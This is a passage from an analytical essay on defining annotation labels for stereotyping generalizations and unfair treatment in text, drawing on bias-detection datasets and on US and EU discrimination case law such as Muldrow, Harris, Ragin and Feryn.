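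Only about 6% of the sentences generalized about a group. For example, "My French friends think I am rude" contains both "French" and "rude" but makes no claim about French people. A program that counted every such pair as a generalization would be wrong far more often than right. It would also treat groups unequally, because the share of sentences that generalized varied widely between groups.

Davani and colleagues divide generalizations into those that a writer promotes and those that a writer only mentions. Annotators judge from the sentence whether its writer seems to believe the claim. "Although everyone thinks French people love cheese, he hates cheese" mentions a generalization without endorsing it. In English, 79% of the generalizations were promoted, compared with 45% in Arabic. The distinction is useful because chatbot developers may want to block promoted generalizations but still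 let the chatbot discuss prejudice.

The formal definition is stricter than the examples. It requires a suggestion that a characteristic applies to "all members" of a group, but the annotation manual includes "Travelers will find Turks to be exceptionally gracious hosts" as a positive example, and that sentence allows for exceptions. In practice, annotators were labelling generics as well as universal claims, and the definition should have explicitly included both.

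Under the manual's definition, a generalization can be accurate or inaccurate, so a true statement can still receive this label. The manual gives no rule for statements about averages. "On average, women live longer than men" is a broad claim about women, but it doesn't suggest that every woman outlives every man, and two careful annotators could reasonably disagree about whether to label it a generalization.

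Agreement between annotators depended heavily on the language. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.87 in English but only 0.44 in Arabic and 0.46 in Bengali. Detectors' performance also varied by language. Davani and colleagues scored detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall at every threshold. A perfect detector would score 100, and random guessing would score about 6 on this data. The best detector scored about 58 overall, with 76 in French and 18 in Bengali.

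Training only on the English sentences reduced the overall score to about 46. Adding machine translations of those sentences barely helped one of the two models and made the other worse. A team detecting generalizations in Arabic therefore needs Arabic sentences and Arabic-speaking annotators, even if it has a good English dataset.

### How general a claim is

A yes-or-no label treats "Germans are punctual" and "Every German is always punctual" alike. According to Beukeboom, researchers who want to measure the difference have to consider generalization across both people and situations. A speaker generalizes across people by moving from "this German" to "these Germans" to "Germans", and across situations by moving from "He hits B", which describes a single act, to "He is aggressive", which describes a lasting trait. The sentence "Germans are aggressive" generalizes across both people and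 situations.

People tend to describe behaviour in more general terms when it fits a stereotype. In Beukeboom's example, a speaker who sees a man in tears describes the event, "the man is crying", but says "the woman is emotional" about a woman in tears. A label restricted to claims about whole groups would miss the description of the woman, even though that description presents one occasion as a trait.

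*Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* (Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid, 2025) turns these ideas into a checklist. Some items cover whether the reference to the group is a noun, whether it is insulting, and whether it covers the whole group, a subset or an individual. Others cover what the sentence ascribes to the group, such as a lasting trait or behaviour in one situation. Two annotators applied the checklist to 100 stereotyped sentences from CrowS-Pairs and agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.96. Their agreement was much higher than annotators usually achieve when they judge bias directly, probably because most of the questions are about grammar.

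The researchers then combined the answers into a score:

score = b₀ + b₁A₁ + b₂A₂ + … + bₙAₙ

Each A is 1 if the sentence has a certain feature and 0 otherwise, and each b is the weight of that feature. A sentence that refers to no group scores 0. Görge and colleagues estimated the weights from an earlier study in which people ranked the same sentences by how strong the stereotypes seemed. How generally a sentence referred to the group influenced the score most. This supports the idea that generalizing makes a stereotype seem stronger, though 100 sentences about race and gender is a small sample.

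The score is easy to explain, but it measures only a sentence's form. "Blacks don't get into nature very much" and a sentence claiming that Black people will steal anything both score 0.629, although people ranked the second higher. A sentence beginning "All Black people are" gets the same score, because the checklist does not distinguish generics from universal claims. All 100 sentences were already known to be stereotypes, so they can't be used to test how well the score separates stereotypes from ordinary sentences. The checklist's overview table also needs correcting before reuse, because it lists lasting traits as weakening the impression of a fixed nature, whereas in the underlying theory they strengthen it.

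Language models can fill in much of the checklist. Llama 3.3, an openly available model, matched the annotators on 81% of the items, and GPT-4 matched them on 83%, though both models are now old. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, included stereotype filtering based on sociolinguistics in a larger system for cleaning training data. The models they fine-tuned on the cleaned data did not consistently do better on bias benchmarks, so a filter that works well on text may have little effect on a model trained on that text.

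Damo, Urios Alacreu and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Stereotypes*, use three categories instead of a score. They study counterspeech, which means replies that challenge hateful messages, and they label the "scope" of the stereotype in each message:

- Universal claims allow no exceptions, often because they contain a word such as "all".
- Majority claims are statistical or generic.
- Essentialist claims present a trait as inherent, biological or fixed.

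Among the English messages, annotators labelled 339 as majority, 89 as essentialist and 47 as universal. The proportions were similar in Spanish and Italian, as expected for translations of the same messages. Agreement on scope was good, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92 in English, 0.81 in Spanish and 0.77 in Italian. Agreement on whether a message contained a stereotype at all was considerably lower, at 0.54 in English, so annotators apparently found this harder to judge than how far a stereotype extends.

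The categories still combine claims that a taxonomy should separate. "Most Germans are punctual" and "Germans are punctual" both count as majority claims here, but a survey that could refute the first would not settle the second. Essentialism is also a different kind of property from the other two, so a claim can fit more than one category. "All women are naturally bad at driving" is both universal and essentialist, but annotators have to choose one label.

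Damo and colleagues found that language models wrote more specific and convincing replies when their instructions described the stereotype in this way. But the instructions gave the scope together with the type of trait and whether the stereotype was explicit, so the experiment doesn't show how much the scope helped.

### When an average is exempt

The clearest rule for averages comes from *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026). Fettach and De Bie labelled 50 English news articles for passages that may exploit readers' mental shortcuts, with stereotyping as one of nine categories. Their codebook counts generic statements such as "Women are..." as stereotyping but exempts "properly hedged statistical claims", such as those with "on average" or "in this sample". The sentence about women's longevity is therefore exempt.

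The rule is sensible for journalism, because a claim about an average is weaker than a generic, and reporters could hardly cover health, pay or education without comparing groups. But the codebook doesn't explain what makes a hedge proper. It lists "Immigrants tend to..." as a sign of stereotyping, although "tend to" is also a hedge. An annotator who only looked for the approved words would have to exempt "On average, women are gossips", which sounds like a statistic but includes no measurement.

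Fettach and De Bie also count a statistic as stereotyping when the text applies it to an individual without a hedge. This resembles the reasoning in *Manhart*, though the annotators were looking for a sentence that misleads a reader and the Court was considering a deduction from someone's pay.

BAIT and GeniL can also label quotations differently. BAIT's annotators judge the cue that a passage gives its reader, whatever the author intended, while GeniL's annotators judge whether the author seems to believe the claim. A news report that quotes a politician's remark about immigrants could therefore count as stereotyping in BAIT and as a mere mention in GeniL.

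The two annotators agreed moderately on stereotyping in BAIT, with a kappa of 0.53 for whether an article contained it and an F1 of 0.46 for the overlap between the words they marked. These figures are rough because only 14 articles in the final version contained any stereotyping.

The table applies four definitions of a generalization, or of stereotyping in BAIT's case, to the same sentences. Some of the answers are judgment calls.

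| Sentence | GUS | Hitti and colleagues | Davani and colleagues | Fettach and De Bie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Women are gossips." | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "On average, women live longer than men." | Probably | No | Unclear | No |
| "All boys are aggressive." | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "A programmer must always carry his laptop with him." | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Probably not |

### Sorting general statements step by step

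Annotators can avoid many of these problems by first recording what kind of claim a passage makes and leaving the decision about bias until later. They ask these questions in order for each claim:

1. Does the passage ascribe a trait, role or way of behaving to a group, or to someone because of their group? If not, it is a mention of a group. "My French friends think I am rude" is a mention. So is "She was refused promotion because she had a child", since it ascribes nothing to mothers, although the employer may have done so.
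2. Does the passage draw a conclusion about a particular person from their group? If so, it is an application to an individual. "Mary must love dolls" is an application when the reason given is that she is a girl. Prescriptions count too, so "She should dress more femininely if she wants promotion" belongs here if annotators think the advice depends on her being a woman.
3. Does the passage report something measurable and limit it to an average, a share or a sample? If so, it is a hedged statistic. The claim about longevity passes both parts of this test. "On average, women are gossips" fails the first part.
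4. Does the passage say that every member of the group has the trait, or that none does? If so, it is a universal claim, such as "All boys are aggressive". The word "always" is not enough, because "Women always gossip" generalizes across occasions and could still allow for a few discreet women.
5. Anything left is a generic. This includes claims with a vague hedge, such as "Immigrants tend to be lazy", and singular forms such as "A girl wears pink".

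A sentence can contain more than one claim. In "Mary must love dolls because all girls like playing with them", annotators would label the words about Mary as an application and the words about girls as a universal claim. In the sentence about the programmer, they would label a generic claim about programmers. The pronoun needs its own label if the researchers want to study it.

Two more fields are worth adding, one for whether the writer endorses the claim and one for whether the text presents the trait as innate. Accuracy does not need a field because it does not affect any of the five answers.

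Users can then choose the categories that suit their purpose. A forum moderator might review universal claims, generics and applications, and ignore hedged statistics. A lawyer reviewing a pension scheme would also want to see hedged statistics, because the deductions in *Manhart* were based on one.

Annotators should also see the surrounding text. Davani and colleagues give the example of a writer who describes meeting a French man at a train station and adds, in a separate sentence, "Of course, he was rude!" The two sentences together apply a stereotype to an individual, but neither generalizes about French people on its own, so an annotator who sees them one at a time will miss it.

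## Defining a label for unfair treatment

Annotators can find a generalization in the text itself, but unfair treatment usually happens outside it, such as in a manager's office or on a payroll. A writer can complain about unfair treatment, call for it or excuse it, and can also be very rude without treating anyone unequally. Discrimination law is a useful starting point because lawyers have to distinguish these cases in detail.

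### The parts of a discrimination claim

Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, divide UK discrimination law into elements that people who build decision software can check one by one. American claims have similar parts, and the case of Jatonya Muldrow, a police sergeant in St. Louis, illustrates them. From 2008 to 2017 she worked in plain clothes in the department's Intelligence Division. A new commander then asked to replace her with a man, and the department moved her to a uniformed job. When she sued under Title VII, her claim needed seven things:

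- A duty-bearer, meaning someone who has to obey the law in question. The city was her employer, so it had to obey Title VII. Someone who refuses to marry a person because of their race is not a duty-bearer and breaks no law.
- A regulated setting, such as employment, housing or lending.
- An act, which here was the transfer.
- A protected ground. Muldrow's was sex. Sargeant and Magnusson contrast this with a lender who rejects an applicant for using an Android phone instead of an iPhone. Many people would call that unfair, but UK law allows it because neither spending habits nor poverty is a protected characteristic.
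- A causal link between the ground and the act. A common test is whether the person would have received the same treatment but for the protected characteristic.
- A harm. Muldrow kept her rank and pay, but she lost her take-home car, her regular hours and her work with senior officials.
- No valid defence. An American employer can occasionally show that a job really requires someone of one sex. UK law generally accepts no justification for direct discrimination, however good the motive, though it does for indirect discrimination.

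### How much harm the law requires

In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that an employee who challenges a transfer has to show "some harm" to an identifiable term or condition of employment, but the harm need not be significant. The lower courts had dismissed Muldrow's case because her transfer had not caused a "materially significant disadvantage". The Court explained that to "discriminate against" someone means to treat them worse, and that Congress did not say how much worse. It sent the case back without deciding whether the city had discriminated.

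The harm to Muldrow becomes visible only when someone compares her old job with her new one. A program that looks for harsh words would therefore miss it if the transfer order were politely worded.

The law sets a higher standard for hostile remarks. Teresa Harris was a manager at Forklift Systems, an equipment rental company, for two and a half years. Its president, Charles Hardy, told her in front of colleagues, "We need a man as the rental manager", and on other occasions, "You're a woman, what do you know". He suggested that they go to a Holiday Inn to negotiate her raise, and he threw objects down and asked women to pick them up. When Harris complained, Hardy apologized and promised to stop, but he started again within weeks and she quit.

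In *Harris v. Forklift Systems, Inc.* (1993), the Supreme Court unanimously held that harassment can violate Title VII without causing serious psychological harm. The trial court had agreed that some of the comments would offend a reasonable woman, but it ruled against Harris because it did not think they were severe enough to seriously affect her psychological well-being. Under the Supreme Court's test, harassment violates Title VII if it is "severe or pervasive" enough to create a hostile or abusive working environment. Both the victim and a reasonable person must find the environment hostile or abusive. Courts consider all the circumstances, including how often the conduct occurred, how severe it was, whether it was threatening or humiliating rather than "a mere offensive utterance", and whether it interfered with the victim's work.

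Justice Antonin Scalia joined the opinion but complained that it did not say how much of each factor was necessary, though he admitted that he knew of no better test. An annotator who has only one sentence can hardly apply a standard that a Supreme Court justice found vague even with the whole history in front of him.

*Muldrow* concerned a transfer and did not replace the test for harassment. The Court also noted that an employee who claims retaliation for complaining about discrimination must show a "materially adverse" action, meaning one that causes significant harm. American employment law therefore has at least three thresholds of harm, and the label "unfairness" does not indicate which of them, if any, its creators meant.

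### Two example sentences against the elements

The table checks the third and seventh example sentences against the seven parts of a claim.

| Element | "She was refused promotion because she had a child." | "You are an idiot." |
|---|---|---|
| Duty-bearer | Probably an employer | Unknown |
| Regulated setting | Employment | Unknown |
| Act | Refusing a promotion | Only the insult |
| Protected ground | Possibly sex | None |
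| Causal link | The writer asserts one with "because" | None |
| Harm | A lost promotion | Perhaps hurt feelings |
| Defence | Unknown | The question does not arise |

The sentence about promotion reports possible discrimination. Title VII does not list parenthood as a protected characteristic, so a lawyer would ask how the employer treated fathers. In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer needs a justification to have different hiring policies for mothers and fathers of young children. The sentence itself is not biased language, and the woman's lawyer may well have written it.

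"You are an idiot" is offensive, but it mentions no group and no decision. It could become evidence of unfair treatment if a manager said it daily to the women on his team and never to the men, though a lawyer would need a record of what he said to everyone.

The GUS definition of unfairness, "Any harsh or unjust characterization or offensive language", requires none of the seven elements. It is based on harsh wording rather than unequal treatment. Even the word "unjust" applies to how someone is described, not how they are treated. The results can be odd even by that standard. Powers and colleagues' prompt for language models includes a sample sentence about a young activist's naive understanding of politics. The sample output marks "young" as both a generalization and unfair, although the word is not harsh.

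The data probably contains sentences about unequal treatment. The first version of the paper, *GUS-Net* (Powers, Mavani and colleagues, 2024), gives a prompt for generating biased sentences that includes the instruction to "imply discrimination". The annotation scheme has no label for discrimination, so users cannot retrieve any such sentences separately from the insults.

Other researchers have reused the label. *LLM BiasScope* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing bias in chatbots' answers, adopts the GUS categories and refers to "unfair attributions". This is a better name than "unfairness" because an attribution is a description. But someone who sees only "unfairness" in such a tool could still think it has found discrimination.

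### Reporting, threatening, recommending, defending and performing

A label for unfair treatment has to distinguish between the things a writer can do with it. All of these sentences concern an employer who does not promote mothers:

- Reporting: "She was refused promotion because she had a child."
- Threatening: "If you get pregnant, you can forget about that promotion."
- Recommending: "Don't promote her, she has small children."
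- Defending: "It makes sense to pass over mothers, because they leave at five."
- Performing: "We have decided not to promote you because you have a child."

The last sentence carries out the treatment it describes only if it comes from someone with the power to decide, for example in a letter from the employer. No one is promoted or demoted when the same words appear in a novel. Some job advertisements also come close to carrying out the treatment they describe.

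None of the five sentences contains an insult, so an annotator looking for harsh wording might label none of them. If an annotator instead labeled all five "discrimination", a forum that automatically removed everything with that label would delete a woman's complaint along with the manager's excuse. A human resources department would also want to handle reports and recommendations differently, since it may need to investigate a report but stop a recommended decision before it happens.

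Annotators can usually recognize a report without deciding whether it is true. They should record it as an allegation, and record denials such as "Nobody here lost a promotion for having a child" separately. Threats are harder to recognize because they depend on who is speaking. Hardy's "We need a man as the rental manager" would be an opinion if a customer said it, but Hardy ran the company where Harris was a manager, so it could be a recommendation or a threat to her job.

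A passage can do more than one of these things, so annotators should be able to choose more than one. For example, "They passed her over, and rightly, because mothers leave at five" reports a decision and defends it.

### Accounts of sexism in 23 categories

Parikh, Abburi and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-label Categorization of Accounts of Sexism using a Neural Framework*, labelled text that consists almost entirely of reports, taken from the Everyday Sexism Project, a website where people describe sexism they have experienced or witnessed. With guidance from a social scientist, the researchers defined 23 categories, and an account could belong to several. Some category names also appear in law or official statistics. The table compares five of these categories with the legal or statistical concepts that share their names.

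| Category | Definition in the dataset | Legal or official concept | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay gap | Unequal salaries for men and women for the same work profile | Unequal pay for equal work | Leaves out lawful reasons for a difference, such as seniority |
| Hostile work environment | Sexism at work, or a co-worker's sexist act elsewhere that makes work uncomfortable | Discriminatory conduct severe or pervasive enough to create an abusive environment | Has no threshold for severity or frequency |
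| Sexual harassment | Any sexually objectionable behaviour short of assault | Unwelcome sexual conduct that affects someone's job or working environment | Does not require a workplace or any effect on work |
| Motherhood-related discrimination | Shaming, prejudice or other misconduct related to motherhood, including violations of reproductive rights | Discrimination because of sex or pregnancy | Includes remarks that accompany no decision |
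| Rape | The FBI's expanded definition | The same definition | The FBI wrote it for crime statistics, not for trials |

The label "pay gap" is close to the law on equal pay, though an economist would expect it to mean the difference between men's and women's average earnings across all jobs. "Hostile work environment" is much further from the legal term. One account with this label came from a woman who overheard a co-worker say that she should be in more team photos because she was "pleasing to the eye". A court would probably treat this remark on its own as a mere offensive utterance.

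The scheme handles the sentence about the refused promotion better than GUS does. An annotator could easily label it as motherhood-related discrimination, because that category covers what happened to the woman, not the tone of the sentence.

Ten annotators, most of whom had formally studied gender or sexuality, categorized more than 21,000 accounts, with two annotators assigned to each account. Their average Cohen's kappa across the categories was 0.584, which is moderate agreement for trained people with detailed guidelines. The researchers kept accounts on which both annotators had chosen exactly the same categories. For some of the others, annotators reviewed only the disputed categories. The final dataset has 13,023 accounts.

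For the detector, Parikh and colleagues reduced the 23 categories to 14 by merging those with fewer than 400 accounts into others. "Pay gap" became part of "Hostile work environment". This gave the detector more examples of each category, but it combined two different legal problems, either of which can occur without the other. A researcher studying pay would need to use the original 23 labels, which the dataset retains.

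The best detector had an average F1 of about 0.68 across the 14 categories, compared with 0.65 for the strongest existing methods and 0.14 for random guessing. The models date from 2019, so current ones may do much better. The researchers discarded some of the disputed accounts before testing, so the detector might do worse on ordinary posts from the website. Every account in the data is about sexism, so the test does not show whether the detector can distinguish such accounts from unrelated complaints.

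Karami, Swan and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden in Plain Sight For Too Long*, took 2,362 workplace stories from the same website and began with the EEOC's definitions. They used "sex discrimination" for unfavourable treatment that is not harassment, such as leaving a woman out of meetings and work trips that her male colleagues attend. They used a program to group words that tend to occur together, rather than defining categories in advance. Three researchers then read the top stories in each group and agreed on a topic. They kept 23 of the 30 topics and sorted them into three themes.

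The three themes were sex discrimination, such as lower pay and missed promotions; unwanted sexual attention; and a combination of sex discrimination and gender harassment, which includes sexist jokes and insults. Unequal treatment and hostile words often occur together in real accounts, so a taxonomy should keep separate labels for them and let annotators apply both to one passage.

### Why a sentence cannot have a disparate impact

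The examples so far mostly concern disparate treatment. Disparate impact is even harder to turn into a text label. Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, show that machine learning researchers had changed the meaning of both terms before anyone applied them to biased wording. Researchers in that field often use "disparate treatment" to mean using a protected characteristic in a decision, and "disparate impact" to mean any difference in outcomes between groups.

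In American law, disparate treatment depends on intent. Xiang and Raji argue that an algorithm cannot have intent, so it is doubtful whether the concept applies to the software rather than the people who use it. A disparate-impact case starts with unequal outcomes, but it also depends on the employer's justification and any alternatives.

An annotator cannot tell from the wording of "Applicants must have a high school diploma" whether the requirement affects two groups unequally. In North Carolina, where *Griggs* arose, Black men met it at about 35% of the rate for white men, far below the four-fifths rule of thumb. If another company used the same sentence in a town where 90% of both groups have a diploma, there would be no disparity.

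Even in North Carolina, an annotator could not have told from the sentence whether the work required a diploma or whether another test would have served as well. An annotator could reasonably mark diploma and height requirements as "worth checking", but that would produce a list of rules to investigate, many of which would turn out to be lawful.

Disparate impact can apply to a text detector as a whole. Suppose an employer runs job applications through a bias detector and rejects every applicant whose letter is flagged. If the detector flags letters from one ethnic group far more often, the screening could have a disparate impact on that group. Labelling more sentences would not settle this, because someone would have to compare rejection rates and check whether the flags are related to the job.

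Preventing a disparate impact can also lead to a claim of disparate treatment. Xiang and Raji discuss *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion process for firefighters because no Black candidates would have been promoted. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. An annotator would have to take a side in that dispute to decide whether "We threw out the results because no Black firefighters would have been promoted" describes unfair treatment or a remedy for it.

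### Disparate-impact enforcement in late 2026

The federal government has largely turned against disparate impact. In April 2025, President Donald Trump issued an executive order making its enforcement a low priority for agencies. The Justice Department's opinion against the EEOC's hiring guidelines and the proposal to withdraw them followed in 2026.

The EEOC has also taken steps that could make such cases harder to build. In July 2026 it moved to end a 60-year-old requirement that tens of thousands of private employers report their workforce demographics each year, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60 years* (2026). In October it voted to rescind 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal histories, as Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. A ban on applicants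 with a criminal record is a typical neutral rule that can exclude one racial group more than another.

None of this changes the statute or stops workers from suing. If a taxonomy's documentation mentions disparate impact, it should cite the statute and give a date, because an EEOC guideline may no longer be in force when someone reads the documentation.

### When treating groups differently is correct

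A label could instead cover every sentence in which someone treats groups differently. This would be easier to apply, but it would include many cases in which different treatment is lawful, sensible or required. For example, if a shop forbids employees to wear anything on their heads, Title VII may require it to make an exception for a Muslim woman's hijab but not for a colleague's baseball cap.

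The example comes from Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded treating all groups the same. They then wrote eight new benchmarks with 2,000 questions each. In half of the questions, the correct answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. The researchers calculate two scores:

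- Difference awareness is the share of questions requiring a distinction on which the model chooses the correct group.
- Contextual awareness measures whether the model keeps its distinctions to the right questions. It is the number of those correct choices divided by the same number plus all the cases in which the model chose a group when it should have treated both alike.

Suppose a model chooses the correct group in 600 of 1,000 questions that require a distinction, and chooses a group in 200 of 1,000 questions that do not require one. Its difference awareness is 600 / 1,000, or 0.60, and its contextual awareness is 600 / (600 + 200), or 0.75. A model that always treated everyone the same would have a difference awareness of 0.

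Two of the ten models, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b, scored at least 0.95 on existing fairness tests but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. Telling models to avoid bias usually lowered their difference awareness. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation changed its answer to neither sex.

The researchers ran these tests in late 2024. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) offers a different explanation for the errors, proposing that models may recognize the relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is a simpler rule. In that paper's tests, models did significantly better when they identified relevant group differences before making the decision than they did with one-step methods. Annotators might also benefit from separating the two steps. They could first record that a passage involves different treatment,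 and leave someone with more information to judge whether it is justified.

Wang and colleagues also separate descriptive questions, which have a factual answer, from normative ones, which depend on values. They therefore let users choose the benchmarks that fit their values and generally advise against averaging the scores. For example, whether the shop must allow a hijab is a descriptive question about American law, but whether more effort should go into recruiting Black management analysts is a normative one. Some forms of that effort are also legally contested. In June 2026 the EEOC withdrew decades-old guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans because it considered the guidance inconsistent with Title VII, as reported in Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*.

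### A moral sense of unfairness

A defender of the GUS label could reply that it need not follow the law. People who call a book review or a nickname unfair usually mean that it is one-sided or undeserved, not unlawful. The law also permits many things that most people would condemn, such as the lender's rule about Android phones. A taxonomy limited to unlawful conduct would miss much of what makes text hurtful. Xiang and Raji note that research on advertising algorithms often covers bias that is not illegal, and they think such work could start a discussion about new legal protections.

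This is a good reason to allow a moral label, but not to leave its moral standard unstated. Wang and colleagues argue that anyone who builds a normative test has to specify the values behind it, so that other people can dispute them. For an unfairness label, the documentation should answer at least these questions:

- Is the label about how a text describes people, or about how someone treats them?
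- Is a harsh description unfair if it is accurate?
- Must the text target a group, or is an insult to one person enough?
- Is it unfair to favour a disadvantaged group? Xiang and Raji distinguish two purposes of discrimination law that lead to different answers. Under anti-classification, nobody should sort people by race or sex. Under anti-subordination, the law should break down hierarchies between groups, which may require unequal treatment. "We gave the apprenticeship to a woman because we have never had one" is unfair on the first view and may be fair on the second.
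- What can users not conclude from the label? A short statement that it does not identify unlawful discrimination would prevent the most serious misunderstanding.

The GUS definition answers the first question because it is about description. Its wording also implies that a harsh description counts as unfair even when it is accurate. The definition does not answer the other questions.

A taxonomy that is meant to find discrimination needs a separate label for treatment, with a definition such as this:

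> A passage concerns **unequal treatment** if it treats someone differently because of a group they belong to or seem to belong to, or if it reports, threatens, recommends or defends such treatment.

Annotators would record which of the five things the passage does, the group, the treatment and any reason the text gives. They would not judge whether the treatment was lawful. "She was refused promotion because she had a child" would be recorded as a report, with mothers as the group and refusal of promotion as the treatment. A shop's notice that allows hijabs but not baseball caps would also receive the label, and the recorded reason would help a lawyer see that the law may require the difference. "You are an idiot" would go under a separate label for insults. "They pay me unfairly" would get neither label unless the surrounding text connected the pay to a group, because people can be underpaid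 for reasons unrelated to any group.

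## Text that is unlawful in itself and text that is only evidence

Annotators usually can't tell from a sentence whether someone has broken discrimination law, but there are a few exceptions. US law forbids certain wording in job and housing advertisements, and EU law can treat an employer's public statement as discrimination even if nobody has applied for a job. A label for these cases can follow a legal test fairly closely if annotators know where the text appeared and who was responsible for it.

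### Job notices under Title VII

Title VII regulates the wording of job notices as well as hiring and pay. An employer, union or employment agency may not publish a job notice that states or implies a preference based on any of Title VII's five protected characteristics (U.S. Code, 2023). A notice can break this rule even if the employer never rejects anyone.

There is an exception for a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning that the job genuinely requires someone of a particular religion, sex or national origin. For example, a film producer can advertise for an actress. The exception does not include race or color, so an employer can't use it to defend a notice that asks for white applicants.

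The placement of an advertisement can also express a preference. Under a federal regulation published on FindLaw, placing an advertisement in a newspaper column headed "Male" or "Female" counts as stating a preference for that sex. A detector given only the words "Machinist wanted, good pay" would miss the preference because it is in the column heading.

HR Daily Advisor's *Be Careful How You Word Your Job Ads* describes the rule as little known and rarely litigated, although a federal court in Chicago has applied it to an employment agency. Annotators therefore have few rulings to consult about borderline job ads, and housing cases are more helpful.

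### Housing advertisements and the ordinary reader

The Fair Housing Act forbids housing advertisements that indicate a preference based on race, color, religion, sex, handicap, familial status or national origin. Familial status mainly concerns households with children, so "No children" would usually be unlawful in an advertisement for a flat.

Judges decide these cases by considering how an "ordinary reader" would understand the advertisement. In *Ragin v. New York Times Company* (1991), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, described this reader as neither unusually suspicious nor unusually insensitive. An advertisement is unlawful if it suggests to this reader that the advertiser prefers or disfavours people of a particular race, whatever the advertiser intended. Applying this test is unusually close to what annotators do, and the GUS codebook has a similar rule about what a reasonable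 reader can infer.

In *Ragin*, Black people looking for homes complained about the pictures in the newspaper's property advertisements. They said that the advertisements had shown thousands of models over 20 years, almost none of them Black, and that the few Black models usually appeared as doormen, maintenance workers or entertainers instead of residents. The court let the case go ahead. It thought that an advertisement showing one white couple, printed two or three times, would normally be lawful, but that a housing complex would be in legal difficulty if it advertised several times a week for a year with white residents and Black custodians. Annotators who saw one advertisement at a time would miss this kind of violation.

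The newspaper also argued that the rule violated its right to free speech. The judges disagreed, citing a 1973 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against a Pittsburgh newspaper that printed job advertisements in separate columns for men and women. The US Constitution does not protect advertising for an illegal activity, and refusing someone a home or a job because of race is illegal. This reasoning would not apply to someone who posts "Women are gossips" on a forum, because the post offers nobody a job or a home.

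The wording of an advertisement can still be ambiguous. In 2009 an agent for the Connor Group, an apartment rental company, described an apartment in Ohio as a "great bachelor pad for any single man looking to hook up". A fair housing organization sued, and a jury decided that the advertisement was lawful. On appeal, the Sixth Circuit held in *Miami Valley Fair Housing Center, Inc. v. The Connor Group* (2013) that an ordinary reader could understand the wording either as an opinion about who would enjoy the apartment or as a preference for single men as tenants.

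The appeals court left that choice to a jury but ordered a new trial, because the trial judge had misleadingly told the first jury that an advertisement could lawfully focus on whether the property suited the renter. The court pointed out that this instruction would permit "Property not suitable for families".

The two appeals courts disagreed about one part of the test. The judges in *Ragin* thought an advertisement indicated a preference if it would discourage an ordinary reader of a particular race from answering it. The Sixth Circuit rejected this because honest descriptions can also discourage people. For example, "walk-up, no elevators" may put off someone who uses a wheelchair, but it expresses no preference about tenants. The Sixth Circuit's version is better for a text label, since annotators can judge what an advertisement expresses more reliably than they can predict how strangers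 will react to it. Annotators should also be able to mark an advertisement as ambiguous, since even judges sometimes find advertisements ambiguous.

### Employers' public statements in the EU

European judges have applied discrimination law to statements outside advertisements. The leading case is the European Court of Justice's *Centrum voor gelijkheid van kansen en voor racismebestrijding v Firma Feryn NV* (2008), usually called *Feryn*. Feryn was a Belgian company that sold and installed doors. Its director said publicly that it needed fitters but could not employ "immigrants", because customers were reluctant to let them into their homes. Belgium's equality body sued the company without a rejected applicant and lost at first, partly because it had no proof that anyone had applied and been turned down because of their ethnic origin.

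A Brussels court hearing an appeal asked the European Court of Justice how to interpret the EU's directive on racial equality. Ireland and the United Kingdom argued that there could be no direct discrimination without an identifiable victim. The Court disagreed. It held that an employer discriminates directly by publicly stating that it will not recruit people of a certain ethnic or racial origin, because this is likely to strongly dissuade them from applying. An employer whose statement deters them may never receive an application to reject.

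The Court also treated such a statement as evidence. The statement creates a presumption that the employer has a discriminatory recruitment policy, and the employer must then prove otherwise, for example by showing that its actual hiring does not match what it said. Because a statement can be both unlawful in itself and evidence of something else, annotators should not have to choose between the two.

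In 2020 the Court considered a case in which there was no job vacancy. *Homophobic Statements and Hypothetical Discrimination* (Passalacqua, 2020) describes how a prominent Italian lawyer, known in the case as NH, said on a popular radio programme that he would never hire a gay person at his firm. An association of lawyers that defends LGBTI people's rights sued him. A court in Bergamo ordered him to pay the association €10,000 and to publish extracts from its order in a national newspaper. NH objected that he had been giving his opinion as a private citizen and that his firm was not recruiting.

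The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Homophobic statements constitute discrimination in employment and occupation* (2020), a press release about the judgment, explains that the law can cover such a statement even when the employer has no plans to recruit. But the link between the statement and the employer's recruitment policy must not be hypothetical. National courts have to consider three things:

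- **The speaker.** The person must have a decisive influence on recruitment, or the public must be able to think so.
- **The content.** As Passalacqua puts it, the statement must express an intention to discriminate.
- **The context.** It matters especially whether the person spoke in public or in private.

An annotator who has only a transcript can judge the content but may know nothing about the speaker. If a listener who employed nobody had phoned the programme and said the same thing, it would not have been discrimination in employment. The Court accepted that the rule limits freedom of expression, but considered the limit proportionate because the rule covers only statements that amount to discrimination in employment or occupation.

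### Workplace remarks and the "stray remarks" doctrine

American courts usually treat remarks at work as evidence of why an employer made a decision, as in *Price Waterhouse*. Inoffensive remarks can also be evidence. In an example from the New York Law Journal, a supervisor praises an older employee as well suited to working with seniors, which may suggest that he thinks her age makes her unsuitable for younger customers.

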